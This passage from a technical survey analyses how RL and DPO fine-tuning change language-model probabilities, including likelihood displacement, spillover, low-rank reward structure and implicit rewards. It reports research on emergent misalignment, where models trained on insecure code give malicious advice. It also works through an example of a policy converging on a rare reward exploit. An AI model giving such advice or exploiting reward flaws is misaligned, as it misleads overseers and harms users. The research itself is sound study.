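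To test this, they let an existing reward model, ArmoRM, play the part of the true reward and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own responses and some between responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking but compressed the differences. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance:

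| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from six reward models, one of them built to be accurate but have low variance,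 so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. Accuracy mattered more later, when gains from the learned rewards levelled off and could reverse.

Low reward variance can mean that the optimum is closer to the base policy, as well as that training is slower. In the local theory, multiplying the reward by 0.1 at a fixed beta cuts the distance to the optimum to a tenth, and training takes just as long to cover 90% of that distance. If beta is also multiplied by 0.1, the optimum stays where it was and training takes ten times as long. A comparison at a single beta therefore cannot show how much of a small gain is due to slow training.

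Variance can also be low because good responses are rare. Suppose an unrestricted policy has one logit per response and assigns probability 0.01 to the only correct answer, which earns a reward of 1. The natural gradient would raise that answer's log-probability about a hundred times as fast as the ordinary gradient. Razin and colleagues consider the natural gradient impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter.

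Some remedies require fewer resources. Ge, Yin and colleagues, in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret GRPO's rescaling of rewards as a separate adaptive step size for each prompt. The rescaling cannot help when every sampled response earns the same reward. Supervised training on good responses first can make them common enough to sample. On some datasets in the 2023 experiments, using only 1% of the prompts for this phase gave about 95% of the reward reached with the full phase.

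### Why preferred responses can become less probable

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. This is likelihood displacement, which an earlier section distinguished from misspecification. The kernel explains how it starts. For one comparison, with score functions $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the preferred and rejected responses, a gradient step moves the parameters along $s_w-s_l$. The log-probabilities then change in proportion to

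$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|s_w\|^2-s_w\cdot s_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_l\|^2 .$$

The gap between the two responses' log-probabilities grows by $\|s_w-s_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response loses probability whenever $s_w\cdot s_l>\|s_w\|^2$. This can happen only if the rejected response has the longer score function, so similarity between the score functions is not enough on its own.

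With logits $(\theta,2\theta,-3\theta)$ and a uniform base policy, the score functions are 1, 2 and −3. If people prefer response 1 to response 2, DPO lowers $\theta$. At $\theta=-0.2$ the probabilities are 24.7%, 20.2% and 55.0%, so the policy gives response 3 more than half the time, although nobody compared it with anything. An unrestricted policy with one logit per response would not do this, because $\|s_w\|^2-s_w\cdot s_l$ would be $1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)>0$.

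Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that displacement can occur even when a model is large enough to express the preference. They trained models on one prompt with two single-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. A network of that size can surely favour "No" on a single prompt, but gradient descent lowered the loss without doing so.

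Their main experiment used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself and marked refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model had to learn to prefer one refusal to another. Training lowered the share of prompts refused from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

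To find the comparisons responsible, Razin and colleagues score each comparison by summing the last-hidden-layer vectors along each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The score has the same form as $s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_w\|^2$. On groups of 512 UltraFeedback comparisons, higher scores went with larger falls in the preferred responses' probability, while the edit distance between the two texts was not a useful predictor. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, as the condition on the score functions suggests. Training on only the 5% of safety comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals.

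### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related squeezing effect. Suppose an unrestricted policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down only the third. The gradient changes the three logits in proportion to 0.90, 0.09 and −0.99. After normalisation, the log-probabilities change by 0.09, −0.72 and −1.80 times the step size. The second response loses probability even though training pushed down only the third, and the already dominant first response gains probability.

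If a DPO comparison pushes the second response up at the same time, the squeeze cancels exactly in this example. It may not cancel with longer responses, because the two pushes apply after different preceding words. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models and tracked many kinds of response. Nearly all became less probable, except the text made of the model's top choice at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. As a remedy, they first trained the model on both preferred and rejected responses, so that DPO no longer pushed down on very unlikely text. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model won 69% of comparisons against a model trained the usual way when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude 3 was.

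Later work has found the same pattern at other scales. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 92,900 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and after one epoch many preferred summaries had become much less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of this drop in probability to a few outlier tokens, so a large drop for a whole response need not mean that most of its words became much less likely.

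Reinforcement learning can also make correct answers less probable. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied one GRPO update at a time to small models on mathematics problems, resetting the parameters after each. On some problems the probability of the correct answers fell or barely rose. The smallest gains came where the incorrect answers were nearly right, and so shared most of their reasoning with the correct ones. Ignoring incorrect answers usually produced larger gains, but over a full training run it lowered average performance by 1.3%. Penalising incorrect answers therefore also helps, and the proposed method weakens the penalty only on the tokens that do the most harm.

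The problem can be worse when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120, correct responses became less probable while the reward was still rising. Their probability then fell faster until training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the right documents, and GRPO penalised that search along with the wrong answer. Penalising drops in likelihood stabilised training and improved benchmark results over plain GRPO by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

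### Spillover between behaviours

The same inner products connect responses to different prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, each has a good and a bad response, and the base policy is uniform. The log-odds of the good response are $\theta_1$ on prompt 1 and $0.8\,\theta_1+0.6\,\theta_2$ on prompt 2. The good response earns 1 more reward than the bad one on prompt 1, and the two earn the same reward on prompt 2. The policy can express this reward exactly, but the direction that changes both log-odds equally has nine times the eigenvalue of the direction that changes them by opposite amounts.

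At large beta, the log-odds on prompt 2 therefore rise at first and fall back later. When prompt 1 has covered 58% of the distance to its target, the log-odds on prompt 2 have reached 34% of that target, and they take over seven times as long again to fall below 5%. Stopping early leaves a change on prompt 2 that the reward does not specify. If prompt 2 is missing from the training data, no training signal reverses the rise, and its log-odds end at 80% of prompt 1's target however long training runs.

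Ren and Sutherland observed a similar rise and fall in supervised fine-tuning. Rephrasings of the training answers, which the model never trained on, became slightly more probable at first and then less probable. Random word sequences, which have little in common with the answers, only became less probable. The model also kept becoming more likely to answer one training question with the correct answer to another, which Ren and Sutherland offer as an explanation for some hallucinations.

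Part of the token-level kernel is the inner product of the last-hidden-layer vectors after two texts. Tomihari measured an average cosine similarity between these vectors for different samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the inner products are all non-negative, this part of the update from a rewarded token favours the same token after every other text. Tomihari argues that RL therefore makes models more confident, and found that the entropy of the first token fell throughout GRPO training. But equal positive rewards for all responses would have no effect on average, since they amount to a prompt-only shift. The policy sharpens only if the reward or sampling noise favours responses that are already common.

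Spillover may also contribute to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault produces broad ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, but not when the training prompts presented the code as educational. A kernel between prompt-response pairs could produce that difference, because the same code has a different score function after a different prompt. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and evaluation prompts more similarly when those activations overlapped more. This evidence is correlational and concerns activations, which account for only part of the kernel.

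## How many reward directions fine-tuned language models use

The dimension of the realisable set is at most the number of parameters. For a large model that limit is in the billions, but ordinary training may use far fewer directions. One way to test this is to fine-tune copies of the same base model on many different rewards and count the directions in which their implicit rewards differ.

### Twenty rewards and the policies they produce

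Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, wrote 20 programmatic rewards, each a simple function of the response's text, such as the average word length, the share of verbs or a readability score. For each reward, they trained a copy of Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, using a LoRA adapter, 28 training steps and a KL penalty weight of $\beta=0.04$. On 2,400 base-model responses to 600 prompts, they computed every reward and every policy's log-ratio to the base policy, $\phi_k=\log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$, which is the implicit reward divided by $\beta$. Subtracting each prompt's average removes shifts that depend only on the prompt.

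They counted directions with the effective rank. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Three directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 3, while shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 1.5.

The 20 weight updates were nearly orthogonal, so their effective rank was close to the maximum of 20, but the log-ratios had only about half the effective rank of the rewards. The local theory allows this result, which Hamidieh and colleagues call surprising. Near the base policy, the overlap between the log-ratios for two parameter changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ is $\Delta_1^\top F\Delta_2$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. If $F$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the log-ratios for the orthogonal changes $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a correlation of 0.98 and an effective rank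 of about 1.06. Near-orthogonal weight updates are also weak evidence of different behaviour, because even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with millions of dimensions.

The low rank of the log-ratios may be due more to training than to the limits of the model. Early in training, a policy expresses each reward direction in proportion to its eigenvalue, so a few directions with large eigenvalues can dominate the log-ratios whatever the reward. Twenty-eight steps may be too few for the other directions to appear.

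A shared drift in style or length would have the same effect. If 20 log-ratios each have a correlation of 0.42 with one another and are otherwise unrelated, their effective rank is about 10, although they still span 20 dimensions. The effective rank is the same if some rewards increase the shared feature and others decrease it. One could test this explanation by removing length and common style features from the log-ratios and recomputing the effective rank.

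The sample of rewards is also narrow. Twenty policies can reveal at most 20 directions, and the rewards all measure surface features of the text. Some nearly duplicate each other, such as average word length and the share of words with three or more syllables.

Hamidieh and colleagues found a similar gap with ten public reward models and PPO, but its size depended on the responses used to measure it. On responses from the trained policies, the effective rank was 6.09 for the log-ratios and 8.00 for the rewards. With another set of four reward models, the log-ratios had a lower effective rank than the rewards only on responses from the base model.

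A regression on the ten public reward models gives clearer evidence of overlap. For each policy, Hamidieh and colleagues predicted its log-ratio from the other nine log-ratios, and its reward from the other nine rewards. The log-ratio was easier to predict in all ten cases, and the median variance explained was 88% for the log-ratios and 50% for the rewards. Part of a new policy's behaviour is therefore already present in policies trained for other purposes, even when the new reward is fairly different.

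### Building a policy from other policies

PoEM, which stands for Product of Experts Mixing, uses this overlap to predict the result of RL without running it. Suppose the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, $r=\sum_k\alpha_kr_k$, and every old policy is the unrestricted optimum for its reward at the same beta. The new optimum is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_k},$$

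because adding rewards adds log-ratios, up to a prompt-only shift.

If the new reward is not such a sum, PoEM estimates the weights from a small calibration set of responses. It scores the responses with the new reward, subtracts each prompt's average score, and regresses the result on the old policies' implicit rewards $\beta\phi_k$, with a penalty on large weights. To generate text, it runs all the models together and adds their next-token log-ratios, each multiplied by its weight. The coverage score is the fraction of the reward's within-prompt variance that the regression explains on held-out prompts.

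Near the base policy, RLHF amounts to regressing the reward on every score function. PoEM regresses it on only a few vectors, which lie in the tangent space if the old policies have stayed near the base. In that case, coverage measured on base-policy responses is at most the fraction of the reward that lies in the tangent space, apart from sampling error. High coverage therefore shows that the model can express most of the reward locally, but coverage may be low simply because none of the old policies moved in the right direction.

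Mixtures of known rewards provide a rough test of whether the realisable set is flat. Hamidieh and colleagues trained policies on 32 mixtures of 2 to 16 programmatic rewards and compared them with PoEM's predictions, which used the true mixture weights. With GRPO, the prediction was closer to the trained policy than the base policy was in all 32 cases, and its median KL divergence was 0.24 times the base policy's. With DPO, the prediction was closer in only 13 cases and the median ratio was 1.05, even though the predictions recovered most of the reward gain. The GRPO policies therefore behave roughly as if log-ratios add, but the DPO policies do not.

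The test allows one correction to the size of the combined log-ratio. GRPO and DPO discard the scale of the reward, so each policy moves about equally far from the base. The average of several policies' log-ratios is smaller, because they partly cancel. For example, four uncorrelated log-ratios of equal size have an average half that size. PoEM therefore scales up the combined log-ratio by a factor computed from the correlations between the individual log-ratios.

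### Does coverage predict success?

To test rewards outside the basis, Hamidieh and colleagues left out each policy in turn and predicted it from the rest. They counted a programmatic reward as covered if its coverage exceeded 0.3. All ten public reward models fell below 0.3 on a version of the score that ignores differences between the policies' average rewards, so they split those rewards at the median instead. The results below are medians. Recovery is the share of RL's reward gain that the prediction achieves, and relative KL compares the prediction's distance from the trained policy with the base policy's distance from it.

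| Policies | Covered? | Recovery | Relative KL | Closer than the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, programmatic | yes | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9 of 9 |
| GRPO, programmatic | no | 0.22 | 1.04 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO, programmatic | yes | 0.69 | 1.28 | 3 of 9 |
| DPO, programmatic | no | 0.29 | 2.01 | 0 of 11 |
| PPO, reward models | yes | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO, reward models | no | 0.43 | 0.99 | 3 of 5 |

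The paper counts a prediction as failed if it recovers less than half of RL's reward gain and also ends no closer to the trained policy than the base policy is. Three of the 23 covered predictions failed, all with DPO, compared with 15 of the 27 uncovered ones. This definition is lenient, since a prediction passes if it either recovers at least half of the gain or ends closer to the trained policy than the base policy is. Judged by distance alone, 7 of the 23 covered predictions and 19 of the 27 uncovered ones failed.

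Coverage is thus informative, but the threshold of 0.3 is less reliable. Hamidieh and colleagues took it from an earlier test of the same policies, and it does not carry over to other sets. With the four reward models above, coverage was below 0.12 for every left-out reward, yet the predictions recovered 56% to 83% of the gain because the reward models largely agree.

Moving further along the available directions does not make up for a missing one. With GRPO, quadrupling the strength of the combination raised median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 for covered rewards, but median recovery for uncovered rewards reached only 0.26. The uncovered rewards may still be realisable, since RL moved the same model towards them.

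The most practical test used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which takes a lot of compute to run on every response during RL. PoEM recovered all of the gain using five policies trained on smaller reward models of the same family. Its prediction was closer to the trained policy than a second RL run was on 325 of 347 prompts. This is only one case, and a favourable one, because the smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data as the large one.

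### The cost of the unexplained part

The regression leaves a gap $g=r-\beta\sum_k\alpha_k\phi_k$ between the new reward and the combined implicit reward. Call the combined policy $\pi_c$ and the unrestricted optimum for the new reward $\pi_r$. Tilting $\pi_c$ by the part of the reward it lacks gives the optimum:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)\,e^{g(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb E_c\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]},$$

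where $\mathbb E_c$ averages over responses from $\pi_c$ to the same prompt. Taking the logarithm of $\pi_c/\pi_r$ and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_r)=\log\mathbb E_c\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]-\frac{\mathbb E_c[g]}{\beta}.$$

For a small random quantity $X$, $\log\mathbb E[e^X]$ is about $\mathbb E[X]+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(X)$. With $X=g/\beta$ the averages cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_r)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_c(g)}{2\beta^2}.$$

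The variance of the unexplained part of the reward therefore determines the error, and one minus the coverage estimates that variance as a fraction of the reward's total variance. The calibration responses should resemble those of $\pi_c$, so Hamidieh and colleagues sample them from the trained policies when the reward is new.

The approximation can fail badly if a rare response has a very large gap. Suppose one in a million responses from $\pi_c$ exploits a flaw in the reward and scores 2 more than the regression predicts, while the gap is zero for all other responses. At a beta of 0.1, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.0002. But the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's probability by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, before rescaling, so it gives the exploit 99.8% of the time and the true divergence is about 6.2. A calibration set of 2,400 responses would have only a 0.24% chance of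 containing the exploit, and coverage would barely change even if it did.

Short RL runs would probably miss this exploit too. The GRPO runs with programmatic rewards drew about 14,300 responses each, so if one response in a million contains the exploit, a run has about a 1.4% chance of sampling it. PoEM could then predict the result of a short run correctly but fail to predict the exploit that longer training would produce. The experiments measure the distance to a policy that training reached, rather than the distance to the unrestricted optimum, which is what the formula describes.

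### Low rank inside a single model

A different kind of low rank concerns the predictions of one model. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, build a table with a row for each opening text $h$ and a column for each pair of a continuation $f$ and a possible next token $z$. The entry is the logit of $z$ after $h$ followed by $f$, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the table has low rank, the model's centred logits after any opening are a weighted sum of those after a few other openings, with the same weights for every continuation. The softmax bottleneck does not imply this, because it limits the rank only of the columns that share a single continuation.

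The full table is far too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, and kept 50 likely tokens for each continuation. The table's singular values, which measure the size of its successive components, fell roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha\approx0.536$ for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The sum of the squared singular values converges only when $\alpha>1/2$. In that case, for any given relative accuracy, some fixed rank is enough however large the table becomes. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo had an exponent of about 0.374 before training, so its low-rank structure comes from pretraining.

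The fixed rank can still be enormous. If the power law with exponent 0.536 held for an unlimited table, a rank of 500 would leave out about 61% of the sum of squares, and leaving out only 10% would take a rank of about $4\times10^{13}$. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a later paper by the same team, reports that the error falls similarly slowly with rank in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The average error is roughly proportional to the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes roughly a thousand times the rank.

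Low logit rank does not imply that the realisable set has few dimensions. Low rank limits how one model's predictions relate to each other, but models with different parameters can have different low-rank logit tables. For example, a table with 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns has 5 billion entries, and the set of rank-100 tables of that size has about 51 million dimensions.

As with the softmax bottleneck, if the tables of logits before and after fine-tuning both had an exact rank of 100, each token-level implicit reward would have a rank of at most 200, apart from normalising terms. This bound may not constrain fine-tuning much in real models, because the error in a low-rank approximation can be small compared with the logits but larger than the change that fine-tuning makes.

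### Training with a handful of parameters

Restricting the parameters directly shows how few dimensions are enough to raise a particular reward. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top .$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the largest singular components of $W$, the small matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. All weight matrices can share the same $u$ numbers, in which case the model has $u$ trainable parameters in total and the realisable set has at most $u$ dimensions.

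Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model learn many irrelevant details of the solutions, while a correctness reward isolates the relevant information.

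They also trained on harder problems and averaged the accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | – |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| All, about 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training 196 parameters gives 87% of the gain from full training for the Instruct model but only 29% for the Math model, so the number of directions needed depends strongly on the base model. Llama models also needed more parameters than Qwen models on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

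A policy can obtain much of a reward by moving in one direction that correlates with it, such as a more careful style of working, without being able to set the probability of each correct answer separately. A high score therefore does not show that the correctness reward lies in a 13-dimensional set. Some of the gain may also not reflect better reasoning. In the experiments on harder problems, which used another prompt format, the untrained Instruct model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and 13 parameters raised this only to 91.8%. Extra parameters generally help, with diminishing returns, as in the AuxDPO experiments.

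In such small sets, researchers can check whether gradient training finds the best policy. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of past parameter settings and uses it to choose new ones to test. They limited the search to roughly the range that GRPO could have reached. Across ten models from four families, the search generally matched or exceeded GRPO's gains with up to four parameters. With two parameters, it beat GRPO by 4.9 points on GSM8K for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, so GRPO had missed a better policy there. The difference was at most 0.2 points for the three base models from other families.

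### Which weights change

Full fine-tuning with RL also appears to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, versus 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Training only the weights that had changed gave nearly the same model.

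Much of this sparsity comes from the number format. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which has so few digits that it rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that most of the sparsity disappears once the analysis accounts for precision, but that RL consistently favours certain weights. The number of changed weights also depends on how long training lasts, and in *Sparsity Curse* (2026) it rose as PPO went on.

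The number of changed weights is a poor measure of dimension. If only 10% of a billion weights can change, they still allow up to 100 million independent directions. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the update to each weight matrix had over 99% of the maximum rank.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the largest singular component of each matrix's update and rescales it to the size of the full update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the resulting model performs about as well on reasoning tasks as the fully trained one. An update can have high rank and still need only one component for similar performance, because rank counts every non-zero component, including those due to noise. Neither the rank nor this result gives the number of reward directions, because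 one training run produces one overall update, which is a single direction in parameter space whatever the rank of its matrices.

### Nearly straight paths

If the local approximation holds throughout a run, training should follow a simple path. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight as a function of the training step. They did this in 13 settings, most with a correctness reward, using models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The typical $R^2$, the fraction of variance the line explains, was about 0.8 in their main run and above 0.7 in every setting, compared with about 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. The log-probabilities of tokens in fixed texts from the base model also changed almost linearly.

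Wang and colleagues prove that, if the score functions stay nearly fixed, the GRPO gradient keeps pointing along the average score function of the base model's correct responses. For a correct-or-incorrect reward, this is the direction of $ADr$, the gradient at the base policy. Because the theorem assumes the local approximation, it cannot be used to confirm that approximation. Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noisy rewards, which cancel out all but the most frequent patterns. Small weight changes do not seem to explain the paths, because the average $R^2$ stayed above 0.7 even for weights that changed by more than 5%.

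An $R^2$ of 0.7 is a weak test of straightness. A straight line fitted to the exponential law from the previous section still has an $R^2$ of 0.88 when the policy has covered 95% of the distance to its optimum and almost stopped moving.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer fit. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction that best describes its path over 500 GRPO steps. The distance moved along that direction was nearly linear in the number of steps, with an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices. Under the exponential law, the policy would therefore have covered no more than about two thirds of the distance to its optimum. The implicit reward would then still depend on how fast the policy moves along each direction, as well as on the training reward.

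Wei and colleagues also used the straight paths to predict the result of training, by fitting the direction and the line to the first 15% to 20% of training and extrapolating to the end. On the MATH benchmark, the extrapolated models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4%, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training. Adding more directions per matrix did not improve the extrapolation. All three models were from the Qwen family and trained on the same mathematics problems, so the result shows that one reward moves a model along a nearly straight line, but not how many different lines other rewards would produce.

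## Reading a reward back out of a fine-tuned model

Anyone who has a base model and its fine-tuned version can compute the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for any response and, if they know beta, the implicit reward. For an unrestricted policy at its optimum, the implicit reward equals the training reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, but for a restricted policy the two can differ enough to rank responses differently.

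### One policy, many training rewards

At an optimum of RLHF, the training reward and the implicit reward differ by a null direction at the trained policy. If we add any such null direction to the implicit reward, the policy still satisfies the optimality condition for the new reward, though it may not be optimal. The log-ratio therefore recovers only one of a large family of rewards that differ by null directions, and it can't be used to determine which of them was the training reward. Near the base policy, the recovered reward has the smallest mean square in the family.

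A policy with logits $(\theta,-\theta,0)$, a uniform base and a beta of 1 has the same unique optimum, $\theta=\log 2$, under the training rewards $(1.39,\,0,\,0.69)$ and $(2.40,\,0,\,3.40)$, even though the first reward is highest for response 1 and the second for response 3. At this optimum, the three responses have probabilities of 57%, 14% and 29%. If $\theta$ increases slightly from there, response 2 loses 10 units of probability and response 3 loses 6 for every 16 that response 1 gains. The second reward is higher than the first by 1.016 on response 1 and by 2.709 on response 3, and the two are equal on response 2. Since $16\times1.016\approx6\times2.709$, these differences cancel, and the small increase in $\theta$ changes the expected reward by the same amount under both rewards.

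In both cases the implicit reward is $(0.54,-0.85,-0.15)$, which is the first training reward with 0.85 subtracted from each entry. Someone who read it as the training reward would predict that people choose response 1 over response 3 in 67% of comparisons. But if the policy was trained on the second reward, people choose response 3 over response 1 in 73% of comparisons.

A model can have an implicit reward even if it was never trained on a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a policy to demonstrations by maximum likelihood is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards $\beta\log p$, where $p$ ranges over the policies in the class. Their objective has an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, but with a KL penalty, too, ordinary supervised fine-tuning produces a policy that is optimal for some reward. An implicit reward is therefore no evidence that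 developers trained the model on one.

### Judging responses outside the training data

Even when a policy can express the reward exactly, a finite set of comparisons does not determine its log-ratios on other responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* raised the question of how DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward function, but reported only initial results. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one preference dataset, once with DPO and once as an ordinary reward model, and measured how often each version ranked the preferred response first. On held-out data from the training dataset the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets it was ahead in over 90%, but the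 gap was modest. They report that accuracy dropped by a mean of 3% and a maximum of 7% for implicit rewards.

The difference carried over to further training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of online DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, labelling new pairs with either kind of reward. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

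Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They compared the two kinds of reward model with the same starting network, data and loss, so that only the formula for the reward differed. The explicit model multiplies the last hidden vector of the whole response by a list of weights, and the implicit model uses the log-ratio. These are the average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

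| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out part of the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out part of the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
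| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and about as well or better when the subject changed. In a smaller test, the training data contained four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, far below chance. Training had therefore lowered the implicit reward of paraphrased agreement relative to paraphrased disagreement.

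Razin and colleagues explain this by following one gradient step. Suppose training changes only the last layer. A comparison then changes the explicit reward of a new response in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_w-h_l),$$

where $h$ is the hidden vector of a response and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected ones. Hidden vectors reflect meaning to some extent, so a paraphrase of the preferred response gains reward too. For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens. A token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in the preferred one contribute the inner product of the hidden vectors before them, multiplied by

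$$\mathbf 1[a=b]-p(a)-q(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

Here $p$ is the next-token distribution at the position of $b$, and $q$ is the one at the position of $a$. Suppose both distributions give "Yes" and "Sure" 45% each and a third word 10%. The coefficient is 0.515 when both tokens are "Yes" and −0.485 when one is "Yes" and the other is "Sure". Words that could replace each other share the available probability, so rewarding one tends to make the other less likely.

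A theorem shows that, for one-word responses, an implicit reward model can fail to generalise where an explicit one succeeds. The loss depends only on the logits of the two words compared, so with fixed hidden vectors, training changes only those words' rows in the output matrix. Two words that never appear in training therefore keep the same reward difference, and the implicit model's accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit model can rank them correctly if the hidden vectors separate good words from bad. The theorem does not explain the reversal on paraphrases, which requires longer responses, where the negative coefficients can favour one unseen response over another. The theorem also assumes that both models can fit the training data perfectly, so it does not cover misspecification.

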